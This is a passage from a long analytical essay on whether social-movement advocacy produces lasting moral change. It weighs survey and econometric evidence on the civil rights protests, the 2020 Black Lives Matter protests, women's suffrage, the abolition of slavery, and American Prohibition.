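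A larger problem than imperfect records is that many southern protests were aimed at people elsewhere in the country. Andrews, Beyerlein and Tucker Farnum argue in *The legitimacy of protest* that living near a protest may have improved some whites' opinion of the movement. But in Birmingham and Selma, organisers expected local authorities to respond with violence, and they wanted the rest of the country to see it and press the federal government to step in.

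Suppose the movement raised support for integration by 20 points everywhere and by another 2 points in the counties where people marched. A comparison between counties would find only the 2 points, because the 20 would cancel out. This is the extreme case of convergence through copying, in which influence spreads so widely that no unaffected group remains for comparison. Biggs and colleagues think the movement strongly influenced white attitudes. They doubt only that its influence would still appear as a difference between counties fifty years later.

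### The protests of 2020

Polls in the 1960s were too infrequent to show how opinion changed from week to week. Researchers can track such changes for recent protests, and *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) does so for 14 protest waves between 2017 and 2022. It compares national opinion before and after each wave began, and counties with and without protests. One of its sources is a survey of about 1,000 adults a day from July 2019 to January 2021.

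Most of the protest waves attracted attention but had little other effect. Tweets and Google searches about a protest's subject jumped, then returned to normal within about two weeks. More people named the subject as one of the country's most important problems, but this effect faded within three or four months. Views on policy hardly changed. The Women's March of January 2017 drew over 4 million people, more than any other wave, but had no consistent effect on attitudes.

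The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Black Lives Matter had campaigned against police violence for several years, but YES! Magazine's *Historically, White Americans Have Failed to See Racism as a Systemic Issue* (2020) reports that its first wave of protest in 2014 had brought little systemic change. In 2020 the share of liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationally, and the share of people who would consider voting for Donald Trump fell by 2 to 3 points.

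Counties with protests moved only 1 or 2 points further than others, and that difference did not hold up once Gethin and Pons controlled for the counties' politics, education and racial make-up. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, also found a large national shift that was no bigger in places with more protest. The protests may have changed opinion everywhere through national news coverage, but Gethin and Pons could not rule out that the video of Floyd's death did so, in which case opinion would have moved without any protests.

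Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, used rainfall to test whether protest itself changed votes. Rain keeps some protesters at home, so if it affects a county's later vote only by shrinking its protests, differences in rainfall work somewhat like a random experiment. They found that protest at first produced a conservative backlash but later raised the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote. They suggest that media attention to violence caused the backlash, which reversed as those images faded, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. Their study is better evidence that protest itself mattered, though it concerns votes within a few months. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), a revised version of their paper, Gethin and Pons also find that the Floyd protests increased support for the Democrats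 and led to more legislative activity on racial issues.

The daily survey ended less than eight months after Floyd's death, so it cannot show whether the 4-point shift lasted. In Pew Research Center surveys, support for the movement fell from 67 per cent of adults in June 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025. Brown, Davila and Hartley (2025), in *What happened to Black Lives Matter?*, even call the movement "all but forgotten". The drop suggests that many of its new supporters in June 2020 were responding to events at the time, though people can lose interest in a movement and keep the views they learned from it.

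### Crediting a national change

No group was untouched by the protests of the 1960s, so the earlier trend is the best available guide to what would have happened without them. White support for integrated schools rose from about a third in 1942 to about half in 1956, a gain of some 1.3 percentage points a year. By 1972 it had reached about 85 per cent, a gain of more than 2 points a year. At the earlier pace, support would have been about 71 per cent in 1972 and reached 85 per cent roughly a decade later.

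Without the movement, agreement among white Americans would also have reached 96 per cent by the early 1990s. On this estimate, the movement sped up the change by about ten years, and none of its effect on answers to this question remained by 1995, even though almost all white Americans agreed by then.

That probably understates the movement's influence. The earlier trend also owed something to advocacy, since civil rights lawyers had spent decades fighting school segregation before they won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Opinion seldom rises steadily until everyone agrees. Without the later protests, segregation might have stayed legal for longer and the trend might have stalled, much as progress towards racial equality did for decades after emancipation. However, the faster rise after 1956 may have had other causes, including the spread of college education and the migration of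 Black southerners to northern cities.

The movement's effect on the law is easier to trace. Within weeks of the Birmingham campaign, President Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act, and the voting rights bill reached Congress ten days after police attacked marchers at Selma. These laws changed the schools and public places where later generations grew up, so they could have shaped the attitudes of children whose parents never accepted the movement's arguments.

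The laws also provoked resistance. *Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini, Tabellini and colleagues, 2023) used county voter registration records from 1956 to 1980 and found that the Voting Rights Act increased registration among both Black and white southerners. The rise among whites was concentrated where voters had elected African Americans to county commissions. Further analysis suggested that the act had a lasting negative effect on whites' racial attitudes.

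Advocacy therefore did much to bring about the laws and probably sped up whites' acceptance of the principle of equality. It is unknown whether fewer whites would accept that principle today if the protests had never happened.

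## Women's suffrage and attitudes to gender equality

The campaigners who won women the vote in the United States and Britain have all died, so suffrage offers a longer test of whether moral change lasts than civil rights or same-sex marriage. American women demanded the vote at a convention in 1848 and won it nationally in 1920, with the temperance movement among their allies. Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification in 1918, and to all women on the same terms as men in 1928. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, male voters kept women out of cantonal votes until Switzerland's highest court overruled them in 1990.

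### The vote stayed and the movement shrank

Only men could vote in the Swiss referendums on women's suffrage, so the results show what men thought. Almost 70 per cent voted against it in 1959, according to SwissCommunity's *It was no accident that women's suffrage came late to Switzerland*, but about two-thirds voted in favour in 1971. Cohort replacement can't explain such a large swing in twelve years, so unless opponents stayed at home in 1971, many men must have changed their minds.

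Protest probably affected when Swiss women gained the vote. In 1968 the Swiss government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting women's political rights. IamExpat's *Over 100 years of struggle* describes the mass protests that followed, and in 1970 the government agreed to another referendum.

The long delay had causes besides men's prejudice. Crain Merz and Hafner (2022), in *Als die Apologetinnen der Männerrepublik die Gretchenfrage der Demokratie stellten*, describe women who organised against suffrage from 1919 because they wanted women to have a separate role in public life. *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (2017) analysed referendums among male voters and concluded that direct democracy made men keener to enfranchise women but also gave them more to lose by doing so. Presumably this is because men who vote on laws themselves give up more power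 when they share the vote.

No major party in any of the three countries has since campaigned to take the vote away from women. Once women can vote, they make up about half of the electorate that would have to support repeal, and each new generation grows up seeing women vote. These effects make the reform harder to reverse than a change of opinion alone.

Nearly every country that holds elections now lets women vote, including some where suffrage campaigns were weak. The American campaign's effect on the belief that women should be allowed to vote has therefore shrunk as countries like Switzerland caught up, though some of these countries may have been copying those where campaigns won earlier. The clearest gain from the early campaigns is that women could vote sooner, in the American case half a century sooner than in Switzerland.

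The movement shrank after winning the vote. The National American Woman Suffrage Association claimed about two million members near the end of its campaign, but its successor, the League of Women Voters, kept only a small fraction of them. A smaller group had an Equal Rights Amendment introduced in Congress in 1923, but Congress did not pass it until 1972, after a new mass movement had formed in the 1960s.

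Women's right to vote did not lead most Americans to conclude that women should have equal roles elsewhere. In 1936 only 18 per cent told Gallup they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The scarcity of jobs during the Depression probably lowered the figure. In 1937, 66 per cent would let women serve on juries, but a year later only 37 per cent would have a woman on the Supreme Court.

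### Ninety years of survey questions

The longest series of polls is on whether people would vote for a woman as president. In 1937, 33 per cent said yes, but the question that year was about a woman "qualified in every other respect", which implied that being a woman was itself a disqualification. By 1949 Gallup was asking about a well-qualified person "who happened to be a woman", and 48 per cent said yes. The change of wording may account for some of that rise. Support reached 52 per cent in 1955, passed 90 per cent in 1999 and stood at 96 per cent in 2011 and 93 per cent in 2020.

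A 2025 poll that seems to show a sharper fall cannot be compared with Gallup's series. The Independent's *Nearly 20% of younger voters say they would not elect a woman* (2025) reports that a quarter of women under 50, and nearly a fifth of men under 50, would not vote for a woman. But the pollsters had asked whether respondents or someone close to them would refuse, so a woman who would vote for a female candidate could truthfully answer yes if her father would not.

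Attitudes to work and family changed later. Since 1977 the General Social Survey has regularly asked four questions:

- whether most men are better suited emotionally to politics than most women
- whether it is much better if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after home and family
- whether a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works
- whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work.

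Answers to all four questions became more egalitarian until the mid-1990s. The share of respondents who rejected the idea that men should earn the money and women should look after the home rose from 34 per cent in 1977 to 63 per cent in 1994, according to Union College's *Stalled gender revolution progressing again*. The share who thought women less suited to politics halved, to about 22 per cent in 1996.

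Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011), in *The End of the Gender Revolution*, found that progress then stalled, with little change between the mid-1990s and 2008. Cotter (2012) reported that support for working mothers had declined after its earlier rise. The stall affected men and women, all social classes, and both liberals and conservatives, so it looks like a period effect. Cotter and colleagues suspected that people had increasingly adopted a new outlook, accepting women's equal rights but still seeing motherhood as women's natural vocation.

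The title of their paper turned out to be premature. In 2018, Cotter reported in The Society Pages that all four measures had risen since the early 2000s and passed their mid-1990s peaks. Someone who judged the women's movement by the trend in 2005 would have concluded its influence had ended.

*Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution* used 45,125 interviews from 1977 to 2016 to estimate how much of the change in attitudes to gender equality came from changes in the population's characteristics. These accounted for almost 78 per cent of the differences between cohorts but only 32 per cent of the change over time. Later cohorts are therefore more egalitarian largely because their members' characteristics differ, but most of the change over time had some other cause, which may or may not have been feminist persuasion.

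### Are young men less egalitarian?

In March 2026 a large survey seemed to show that support for gender equality was reversing among the young. Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) covered 23,268 people in 29 countries. King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) publicised the most striking result. The table compares Gen Z men (born 1996 to 2012) with baby boomer men (born 1945 to 1965).

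| Share of men who agree (%) | Gen Z | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|
| A wife should always obey her husband | 31 | 13 |
| A husband should have the final word on important decisions | 33 | 17 |
| Men are being expected to do too much to support equality | 59 | 45 |
| I define myself as a feminist | 36 | 27 |
| Women with a successful career are more attractive to men | 41 | 27 |

Younger men agreed more with the traditional statements, but also with the last two, which are not traditional. This may be because younger respondents agree more readily with any survey statement, or because the generations contain different mixes of countries. Agreement that a wife should always obey her husband ranged from 4 per cent in Sweden to 66 per cent in Indonesia, and India had both high agreement with this statement and the largest share of self-described feminists.

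The mix of countries could produce a gap between generations even if none exists within any country. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 10 per cent in another think wives should obey, whatever their age. If the first country supplies 40 per cent of the Gen Z respondents but only 10 per cent of the boomers, agreement will be 30 per cent among Gen Z and 15 per cent among boomers. Zee Feed's *That gender survey is BS* (2026) points out that Ipsos published no results by generation within countries, so readers cannot check whether this happened. Gen Z women, at 18 per cent, were also more likely than boomer men to say that wives should obey, which hints that it did.

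Women's Agenda's *Gen Z men far more likely to hold traditional gender beliefs* reports a similar result from Australia alone, which the mix of countries cannot explain. An analysis of a household survey that ran from 2001 to 2023 found that Gen Z men held more traditional views than older men. The statements included "Men make better political leaders than women do", which is a clear test of principle. But some of these men may become less traditional as they age.

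American surveys suggest the opposite. The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think* (2026) describes a poll of 3,003 registered voters in February 2026, in which 52 per cent of men under 45 rejected a return to traditional gender roles, compared with 43 per cent of older men. The under-45 group is broad and could hide a shift among the youngest men. But the American Institute for Boys and Men's *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality* reports rising support for equality among men under 30 on the General Social Survey's long-running questions about politics, work and family.

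Young American men have become less supportive of preferential hiring and promotion of women. White Americans' views on race show a similar gap between support for equality in principle and support for policies to achieve it. The gap also appears in other countries. In South Korea, 60 per cent of men told Ipsos that promoting women's equality had gone so far that it discriminated against men, yet only 9 per cent of South Koreans thought a wife should always obey her husband. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that resistance among young South Korean men was strongest among those who felt furthest below the status they thought they should have.

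Words like "feminist" make attitudes to gender equality harder to track. The American Institute for Boys and Men cites a YouGov experiment in which 32 per cent of Americans called themselves feminists, while 77 per cent of a similar group agreed that men and women should have equal rights and status and be treated equally in every way. A fall in the share of people who call themselves feminists would therefore be weak evidence that support for equality had fallen.

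On present evidence, young American men have not turned against gender equality, though many dislike some of the policies meant to achieve it. The Australian data are a better reason for concern than the 29-country averages.

### Working mothers and enfranchised daughters

Fernández, Fogli and Olivetti (2004) found in *Mothers and Sons* that American men whose mothers had worked were more likely to have wives who worked. This alone is weak evidence that the mothers' work influenced their sons, because such men may also have grown up in places with more jobs for women.

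The three economists therefore used the Second World War as a natural experiment. The armed forces took roughly 40 per cent of men of military age in some states and 55 per cent in others, and more women took jobs where more men had left. In a companion paper, *Preference Formation and the Rise of Women's Labor Force Participation* (2004), they found that women in high-mobilisation states also worked more in the next generation, which was young enough to marry the sons of women who had worked because of the war. Fernández and colleagues argue that growing up with a working mother made these sons a new type of husband, and that more women took jobs as such men became more common.

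The war might also have left employers used to hiring women, which would have helped the next generation of women, whatever their husbands thought. Military conscription caused the original change, so the study is evidence that families pass on a change in behaviour, but not that a campaign can start one.

Swiss cantons gave women the vote in cantonal matters at different times, so women born in the same year were different ages when their canton did so. A woman born in 1950 was 16 when Basel-Stadt enfranchised women, 20 when Zurich did and 40 when a court forced Appenzell Innerrhoden to do so. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2023), in *Women Leaving the Playpen*, used these differences to compare women who had grown up with female suffrage and women who had not.

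The data included two million women in the censuses of 1980 to 2010. Women exposed to suffrage earlier in life were more likely to have jobs and higher education, and they married less and divorced more. The effects were smaller for women who had been older when their canton gave women the vote, as one would expect if people form their outlook early. Women who grew up with the vote also voted more in the long term and felt more in control of their lives.

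Comparing women of different ages within the same canton removes any difference that affected them all equally, but not changes that mainly affected the young. Men usually decided when their canton would let women vote, so an early date may partly reflect changing attitudes among fathers, teachers and employers, who could have influenced girls even without the reform. The outcomes are also choices about work and marriage, so a change in moral attitudes can only be inferred from them. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a suffrage victory affected people too young to have fought for it.

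### Wages, washing machines and the pill

Many economists would attribute less of this change to persuasion. As wages rose, a wife gave up more income by staying at home. Office work needed less physical strength, appliances shortened housework, and contraception let women train for careers before having children. Some researchers trace norms about women's work much further back, to farming with the plough.

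Many Americans probably came to accept working wives because they knew some, and the timing supports this explanation. The share of married American women who had a job or were looking for one rose from about one in ten in 1920 to about three in ten by 1960, while organised feminism was at its weakest. Approval of married women's work rose from 18 per cent in 1936 to 55 per cent in 1969, when the new women's movement was only a few years old.

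Material progress is a poorer explanation for the vote. Switzerland was already one of the world's richest countries when its men rejected women's suffrage in 1959. Material progress also doesn't easily explain why support for equality stalled in the 1990s, since wages and access to appliances and contraception had not declined. Slotwinski and Stutzer also compare women living in the same country at the same time, with access to much the same technology.

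Advocacy helped bring about some of the developments proposed as alternative explanations for changing attitudes to gender equality. Katharine McCormick, a former officer of the National American Woman Suffrage Association, paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Campaigners also pressed for the laws on equal pay and job discrimination that changed what women could earn. Without a women's movement, wives would probably still have entered paid work in large numbers, but it is much harder to see how they would have won those laws.

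## The abolition of slavery

The campaign against slavery began almost 240 years ago, so its results have had longer to fade than those of the suffrage or civil rights movements. It also opposed a much older practice. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) reports that slaves made up about a tenth of England's population in 1086, and that some 42 per cent of New York households held slaves in 1703. Some people had always objected, including four Quakers in Pennsylvania who wrote a protest in 1688. But when British Quakers first petitioned the House of Commons against the slave trade in 1783, one member of the House of Lords called their goal "impossible" because almost every European nation had come to need the trade. By 1838, slavery had ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies.

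### Petitions and sugar

In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker group founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. They campaigned against the shipping of Africans to the Americas and left slavery itself for later, because a ban on the trade seemed easier to win. They campaigned mainly by petitioning Parliament.

| Year | What the petitions opposed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | The British slave trade | over 100,000 |
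| 1792 | The British slave trade | up to 390,000 |
| 1814 | The revival of the French slave trade | about 750,000 |
| 1833 | Slavery in British colonies | nearly 1.25 million |

The 1788 figure comes from UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, and the last from an article of the period in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, an online archive of journals. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, reports the other two. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated the 1792 figure from 44 of that year's 519 petitions, and Jones thinks it is slightly too high. Even so, it is large for a country of about ten million people. The share of petitions signed by a town's ordinary inhabitants rose from about half in 1788 to more than four-fifths in 1792.

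Women had no petitions of their own in 1792, but they could join the boycott of sugar grown by slaves in the West Indies. Thomas Clarkson, the society's travelling organiser, later claimed that 300,000 people had given it up, a figure nobody could check. Jones argues that the boycott drew in men, women and children of every class, and that organisers used it to help raise petitions. The boycott also made the movement look radical, which became dangerous once Britain was at war with revolutionary France.

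The Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. In 1792 it voted to end the trade gradually, by 1796, but the Lords stalled by holding hearings. Jones judges that the cause "had died" by August 1793. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* credits supporters inside Parliament more than mass support outside it.

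Popular opposition to the slave trade had survived. When the peace settlement of 1814 allowed France to resume its slave trade, campaigners collected about twice as many signatures as in 1792, and did so faster. Huzzey cautions in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* that this petition was easy to sign, since even Caribbean slave-owners could support restrictions on a foreign competitor.

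Huzzey's research on Plymouth suggests how the cause survived quiet periods. Sir William Elford chaired the town's committee in 1789 and was among those who requested a new meeting in 1814. Every man who signed a request for an anti-slavery meeting in 1828 had also signed one in 1826. Many of the organisers knew each other through the town's churches, law society, medical society and library, which stayed active when the campaign was not meeting.

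From 1823 the movement campaigned against slavery itself, at first asking only for gradual abolition. Enslaved people added to the pressure, above all through the Jamaican uprising that began at Christmas 1831. Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833 and paid slave-owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Most of the 800,000 people the act covered had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until further protest helped end that system in 1838.

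### War and abolition in the United States

Some American states moved to end slavery before the British campaign began. Vermont's constitution banned it in 1777, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780 under which children born to slaves had to serve their mother's owner until they were 28. Slavery grew in the South. William Lloyd Garrison led the American movement for immediate abolition from the 1830s and visited British campaigners to learn from them. His followers remained a minority even in the North.

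American abolitionists helped make slavery the issue that split the country, but they did not persuade the slaveholding states to give it up. The Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 freed the four million people enslaved there. A change imposed by an army is a harder test of whether moral change lasts than one a majority has accepted, because the defeated side may still believe what it believed before.

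### The end of legal ownership

The legal abolition of slavery has lasted well. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, but its second abolition, in 1848, was permanent. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. No widely recognised government has since defended a legal right to own people. When the armed group Islamic State defended one in 2014 to justify enslaving Yazidi women, even other militant Islamists objected.

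Governments and employers continued to force people to work after abolition. After 1838 British planters replaced many freed workers with Indian labourers, who signed contracts of indenture that made leaving the job a crime. Over a million Indians went abroad under indenture before the system ended around 1920. European governments in Africa cited the suppression of slavery as a reason for conquest, then made Africans build roads and harvest crops. France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

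Some of the largest systems of forced labour came later still. About 18 million people passed through the Soviet Gulag, and Nazi Germany put more than 12 million foreigners to work during the Second World War. Where guards would shoot people for leaving, it made little difference that neither government called them property.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* that 50 million people were in modern slavery in 2021, 28 million of them in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage. Campaigners at an international forum in Nairobi were still citing this total in 2026, and one of them said it was probably too low, according to The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery*.

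The total of 50 million is 10 million higher than the estimate for 2016, but Firstpost reports that forced marriage accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Forced labour therefore rose by roughly 3 million. Nineteenth-century abolitionists would not have counted most forced marriages as slavery, so the 50 million cannot be compared with the number of slaves in 1800. The 28 million in forced labour are about 3.5 in every 1,000 people worldwide, whereas 320 in every 1,000 people in the American South were slaves in 1860. This comparison is loose, because the modern figure includes people trapped for months as well as those trapped for life.

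The campaign's most durable result is that people almost everywhere now reject the idea that one person can own another. Coercion is also harder to sustain on a large scale because owners can no longer use the courts to recover people who run away. But the rejection of ownership did not automatically extend to other forms of forced labor.

### Freedom without equality

Many people who wanted to end slavery did not think Black people were their equals. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker whose pamphlet reached every available British MP in the 1760s, believed that Black and white people had equal abilities. Anthis and Anthis note that this belief was rare even among opponents of slavery. By 1860 every northern American state had abolished slavery or committed itself to doing so, yet only five, all in New England, let Black men vote on the same terms as white men.

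During Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South after the Civil War, Congress extended citizenship and the vote to former slaves, and Black southerners won seats in state legislatures and in Congress. In 1877 the federal government withdrew the last troops protecting Reconstruction governments. White southerners had already used violence to keep Black voters from the polls, and they could now do so with little interference. Over the following decades, southern states added poll taxes, which people had to pay before voting, and literacy tests, which officials applied unequally. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

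Planters also wanted cheap labour. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, describe vagrancy laws, the leasing of convicts to private employers, and the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation whose terror stopped workers from leaving the cotton regions. The Thirteenth Amendment allowed forced labour as punishment for a crime, which made convict leasing legal.

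Neither slavery nor the open sale of people returned. But most of the political equality Black southerners had gained disappeared within a generation, and they did not win it back until the 1960s. The constitutional amendments of the 1860s remained in force on paper, and civil rights lawyers later built cases on them.

### Former slave counties today

Acharya and colleagues asked whether slavery still affects the views of white southerners. They compared the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 with the answers that more than 40,000 white southerners gave in surveys from 2006 to 2011, the same surveys Mazumder used to study civil rights protests. They compared counties within the same state and controlled for conditions in 1860, including population, farm values, inequality of landholding, access to railways and rivers, and the number of free Black residents.

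Where the enslaved share in 1860 was 20 percentage points higher, white residents today are:

- 2.3 points less likely to call themselves Democrats
- 3 points less likely to support affirmative action
- 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale of racial resentment
- 7 points further towards preferring white people to Black people on a 100-point scale of warmth.

The first three differences are small, about a tenth of the standard deviation across counties. The last is larger, but it is based on only about 50 counties.

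Slaveholding and conservative attitudes might both have some older cause. To address this, Acharya and colleagues also estimated the effect of slavery using only the variation predicted by how well soil and climate suited cotton. The estimates roughly doubled. This method works only if cotton land affects today's attitudes through slavery alone, which the researchers call a strong assumption. Good cotton land might also have affected attitudes by keeping a county rural, for example. But outside the South, suitability for cotton had either little relation to attitudes or the opposite relation, which supports the assumption.

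A common explanation is that whites become more hostile where more Black people live. Counties with many slaves in 1860 still have large Black populations, but adjusting for the size of those populations hardly changed the result. White people who moved into or out of former slaveholding counties in the late 1930s also did not differ in age, education or wages from those who moved elsewhere, though five years of migration data provide little evidence about the other 140 years.

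### How a gap survives 150 years

Acharya and colleagues think the differences between counties widened after emancipation, when planters who had lost their slaves had the most to gain from keeping Black workers poor and afraid. Counties where slaves had made up 10 percentage points more of the population had nearly two more lynchings per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930. The researchers also compared counties by how quickly they adopted tractors, which reduced the need for farm workers. In counties with no growth in tractors during the 1930s, a slave share 10 points higher goes with 1.8 points less support for the Democrats today, compared with 0.2 points less where tractors spread fastest.

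The gap must have faded slowly. If it had halved with each generation, a 3-point difference over affirmative action today would imply a gap of almost 100 points five generations ago, which is not believable. Either families were unusually successful at passing on their views, or people kept learning them in segregated schools, churches and workplaces. Acharya and colleagues looked at 241 southerners who were in their last year of high school in 1965, and found that their racial attitudes in 1997 still correlated with their parents' attitudes in 1965. They also found that the effect of slavery was just as strong among whites born after the Voting Rights Act. These findings fit transmission within families, but children usually grow up among the same institutions as their parents, so they do not rule out the influence of institutions.

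The claim that the gap opened only after the war is less secure. Acharya and colleagues rely partly on presidential elections, in which heavily slaveholding counties voted much like others before 1860 but became much more Democratic after Reconstruction. Election returns in that period include votes cast by Black voters, most of whom supported the Republicans. As states disenfranchised them, the Democratic share would have risen most where they had been most numerous, even if no white voter changed his mind. Bateman and Schickler (2023) also critique *Deep Roots*, the book that grew out of the article, reconsidering its evidence and the role of emancipation as a turning point. In a later article, Acharya and colleagues maintain that the correlation is clear and persistent.

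Unmeasured differences between counties could still explain the result, as with Mazumder's study, but it has held up in more checks than his did. It shows that attitudes hostile to a reform can last as long as the reform does. But comparing counties, here as in the protest study, cannot reveal a change that happened in all of them, such as white southerners' rejection of slavery.

### Profit, empire and accident

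Historians have debated for eighty years whether slavery would have ended without a campaign. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that abolition followed economic decline. In his account, the West Indian colonies never recovered from American independence, sugar was overproduced, and British industrialists no longer gained from protecting the planters. He held that campaigners mattered, but that they succeeded when slavery had lost its economic value to Britain.

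Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade, and that their share of British commerce was as high as ever. He concluded that abolition went against Britain's economic interest. In a later remark that Jones quotes, he dismissed the search for economically motivated antislavery elites as "fifty years' futile prospecting". Many historians now accept that the slave economy was profitable in 1807. David Brion Davis made a subtler economic argument, that opposition to slavery appealed to the middle classes partly because it made wage labour look free by comparison.

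Parliament needed pressure to act because the slave system was profitable. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown tries to explain why that pressure came when it did. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Brown argues that losing the American colonies made them anxious about their nation's moral standing, so opposing the slave trade became a way to show that Britain still stood for liberty. Anthis and Anthis add that American independence removed half of Britain's slaves from the empire, along with many of the slaveholders who would have resisted abolition. If Britain had kept the colonies, an abolition movement might have formed much later or not at all.

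The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that changing a society's values can affect the very distant future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he draws on Brown to argue that abolition was not inevitable and that a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. This claim goes beyond what Brown's history can support. Brown gives reasons to think that the British movement of the 1780s was an accident, but a different movement could have arisen in 1830 or 1880.

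### Date or destination

If advocacy affected only when slavery was abolished, slavery should have weakened even where campaigners had little influence, but if advocacy determined whether it was abolished at all, slavery should have remained profitable and respectable wherever nobody organised against it. Harris (2019), in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, recommends comparing regions in such cases, because historians seldom agree on what caused a single event.

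The Netherlands, like Britain, was a rich, commercial and largely Protestant country with Caribbean colonies, but it had no mass movement against slavery. It freed the slaves in those colonies in 1863, 25 years after Britain freed its apprentices. If the British campaign brought freedom forward by only those 25 years, it still gave 800,000 people a total of about 20 million person-years of freedom, ignoring births and deaths. But by the measure of persistence used here, its effect on the law would have fallen to zero in 1863.

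But the Dutch acted after Britain and France, so their date is poor evidence of when slavery would have ended without abolitionists. Britain also used treaties, payments and its navy to press other countries to end their slave trades. Many later abolitions depended on earlier ones, so the long list of countries that abolished slavery is much weaker evidence that abolition was inevitable than it appears.

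Cases of abolition with separate origins would be better evidence, and there are a few candidates. The northern American states began abolishing slavery before 1787, although Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic were already exchanging arguments and pamphlets. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves rose in 1791 and freed themselves independently of the campaign in London. Their revolt suggests that slavery could have ended by force in some colonies, but it depended on the turmoil of the French Revolution, and slave revolts in earlier centuries had almost never ended slavery.

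There is little economic evidence that slavery was dying out on its own. In the American South, slave prices were still rising in the 1850s. Industrialisation alone would not have ended forced labour either, since industrial states used it on an enormous scale in the Gulag and the German war factories. But the spread of schooling, newspapers and elections might eventually have produced an abolitionist movement by giving the enslaved and their sympathisers new ways to be heard.

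Advocacy very probably brought abolition forward by decades. Whether slavery would eventually have ended without it remains an open question. The most useful evidence would come from a slaveholding society that industrialised and became democratic without pressure from abolitionists at home or abroad, but no such society ever existed.

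## Temperance and Prohibition

The United States repealed its constitutional ban on alcohol less than fourteen years after it took effect, whereas no American state restored slavery after 1865. The temperance movement, which campaigned against drinking, had sought such a ban for decades. In 1917 the Senate voted 65 to 20, and the House of Representatives 282 to 128, for the Eighteenth Amendment, which outlawed making, transporting and selling "intoxicating" drinks. The states ratified it in January 1919, and national Prohibition began a year later.

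Congress proposed repealing the Eighteenth Amendment in February 1933, by 63 votes to 23 in the Senate and 289 to 121 in the House. Voters then elected delegates to special state conventions, and about 73 per cent chose delegates who favoured repeal. The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition that December, and the Eighteenth is still the only amendment Americans have repealed.

### From pledges to votes

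The early temperance movement asked individual drinkers to sign a pledge to give up alcohol. Reformers also tried mutual-support groups, medical treatment and alcohol-free entertainment. By 1900 prohibitionists had concluded that only a ban would work, according to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article by the historian Jack Blocker.

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) grew out of protests by Ohio women in the 1870s. The Anti-Saloon League, which worked through Protestant churches, led the movement after 1905. The League focused so heavily on changing the law that it did not require its own members to stop drinking. It backed candidates of either party who would vote "dry", meaning for Prohibition.

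*The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2011) explains that this worked because Democrats and Republicans were often so evenly matched that temperance voters could decide an election by switching sides. The parties split almost identically in the House vote on the Eighteenth Amendment, with 140 Democrats and 138 Republicans in favour and 64 Democrats and 62 Republicans against. The movement also advanced place by place, and the share of counties with some form of prohibition rose from at most 15 per cent in 1900 to almost 80 per cent just before the amendment.

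Despite these victories, alcohol consumption per person in the United States rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, and people in many dry towns could still order alcohol by post. White's *Alcohol Prohibition* quotes a joke by the humorist Will Rogers that Americans voted for prohibition but kept drinking. Blocker thinks many voters wanted to control other people's drinking but not their own.

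### Temperance in the classroom

The movement also tried to reach the next generation through the schools. Mary Hunt of the WCTU led a campaign for laws requiring "scientific temperance instruction", lessons on the dangers of alcohol. Vermont passed such a law in 1882, and by 1901 every state had one. Half of the country's school districts also required a textbook describing alcohol as a poison that always causes addiction.

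Many teachers thought the lessons were unscientific. According to Frances Willard House's *1893*, a group of doctors called the Committee of Fifty published a two-volume report to discredit the lessons, but Hunt and her allies weakened its effect with a widely circulated rebuttal. After Hunt died in 1906, schools merged the lessons into general hygiene classes, which taught that the main threats to health came from people's surroundings.

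Pupils who had the lessons between the mid-1880s and 1906 were mostly in their thirties, forties and fifties in 1933, so they were a large part of the electorate that ended Prohibition. The lessons may still have had some effect. Without them, the majority for repeal might have been larger, and many of the same people had voted for dry laws in the 1910s. To find out, researchers would have to compare pupils who had the lessons with similar people who did not.

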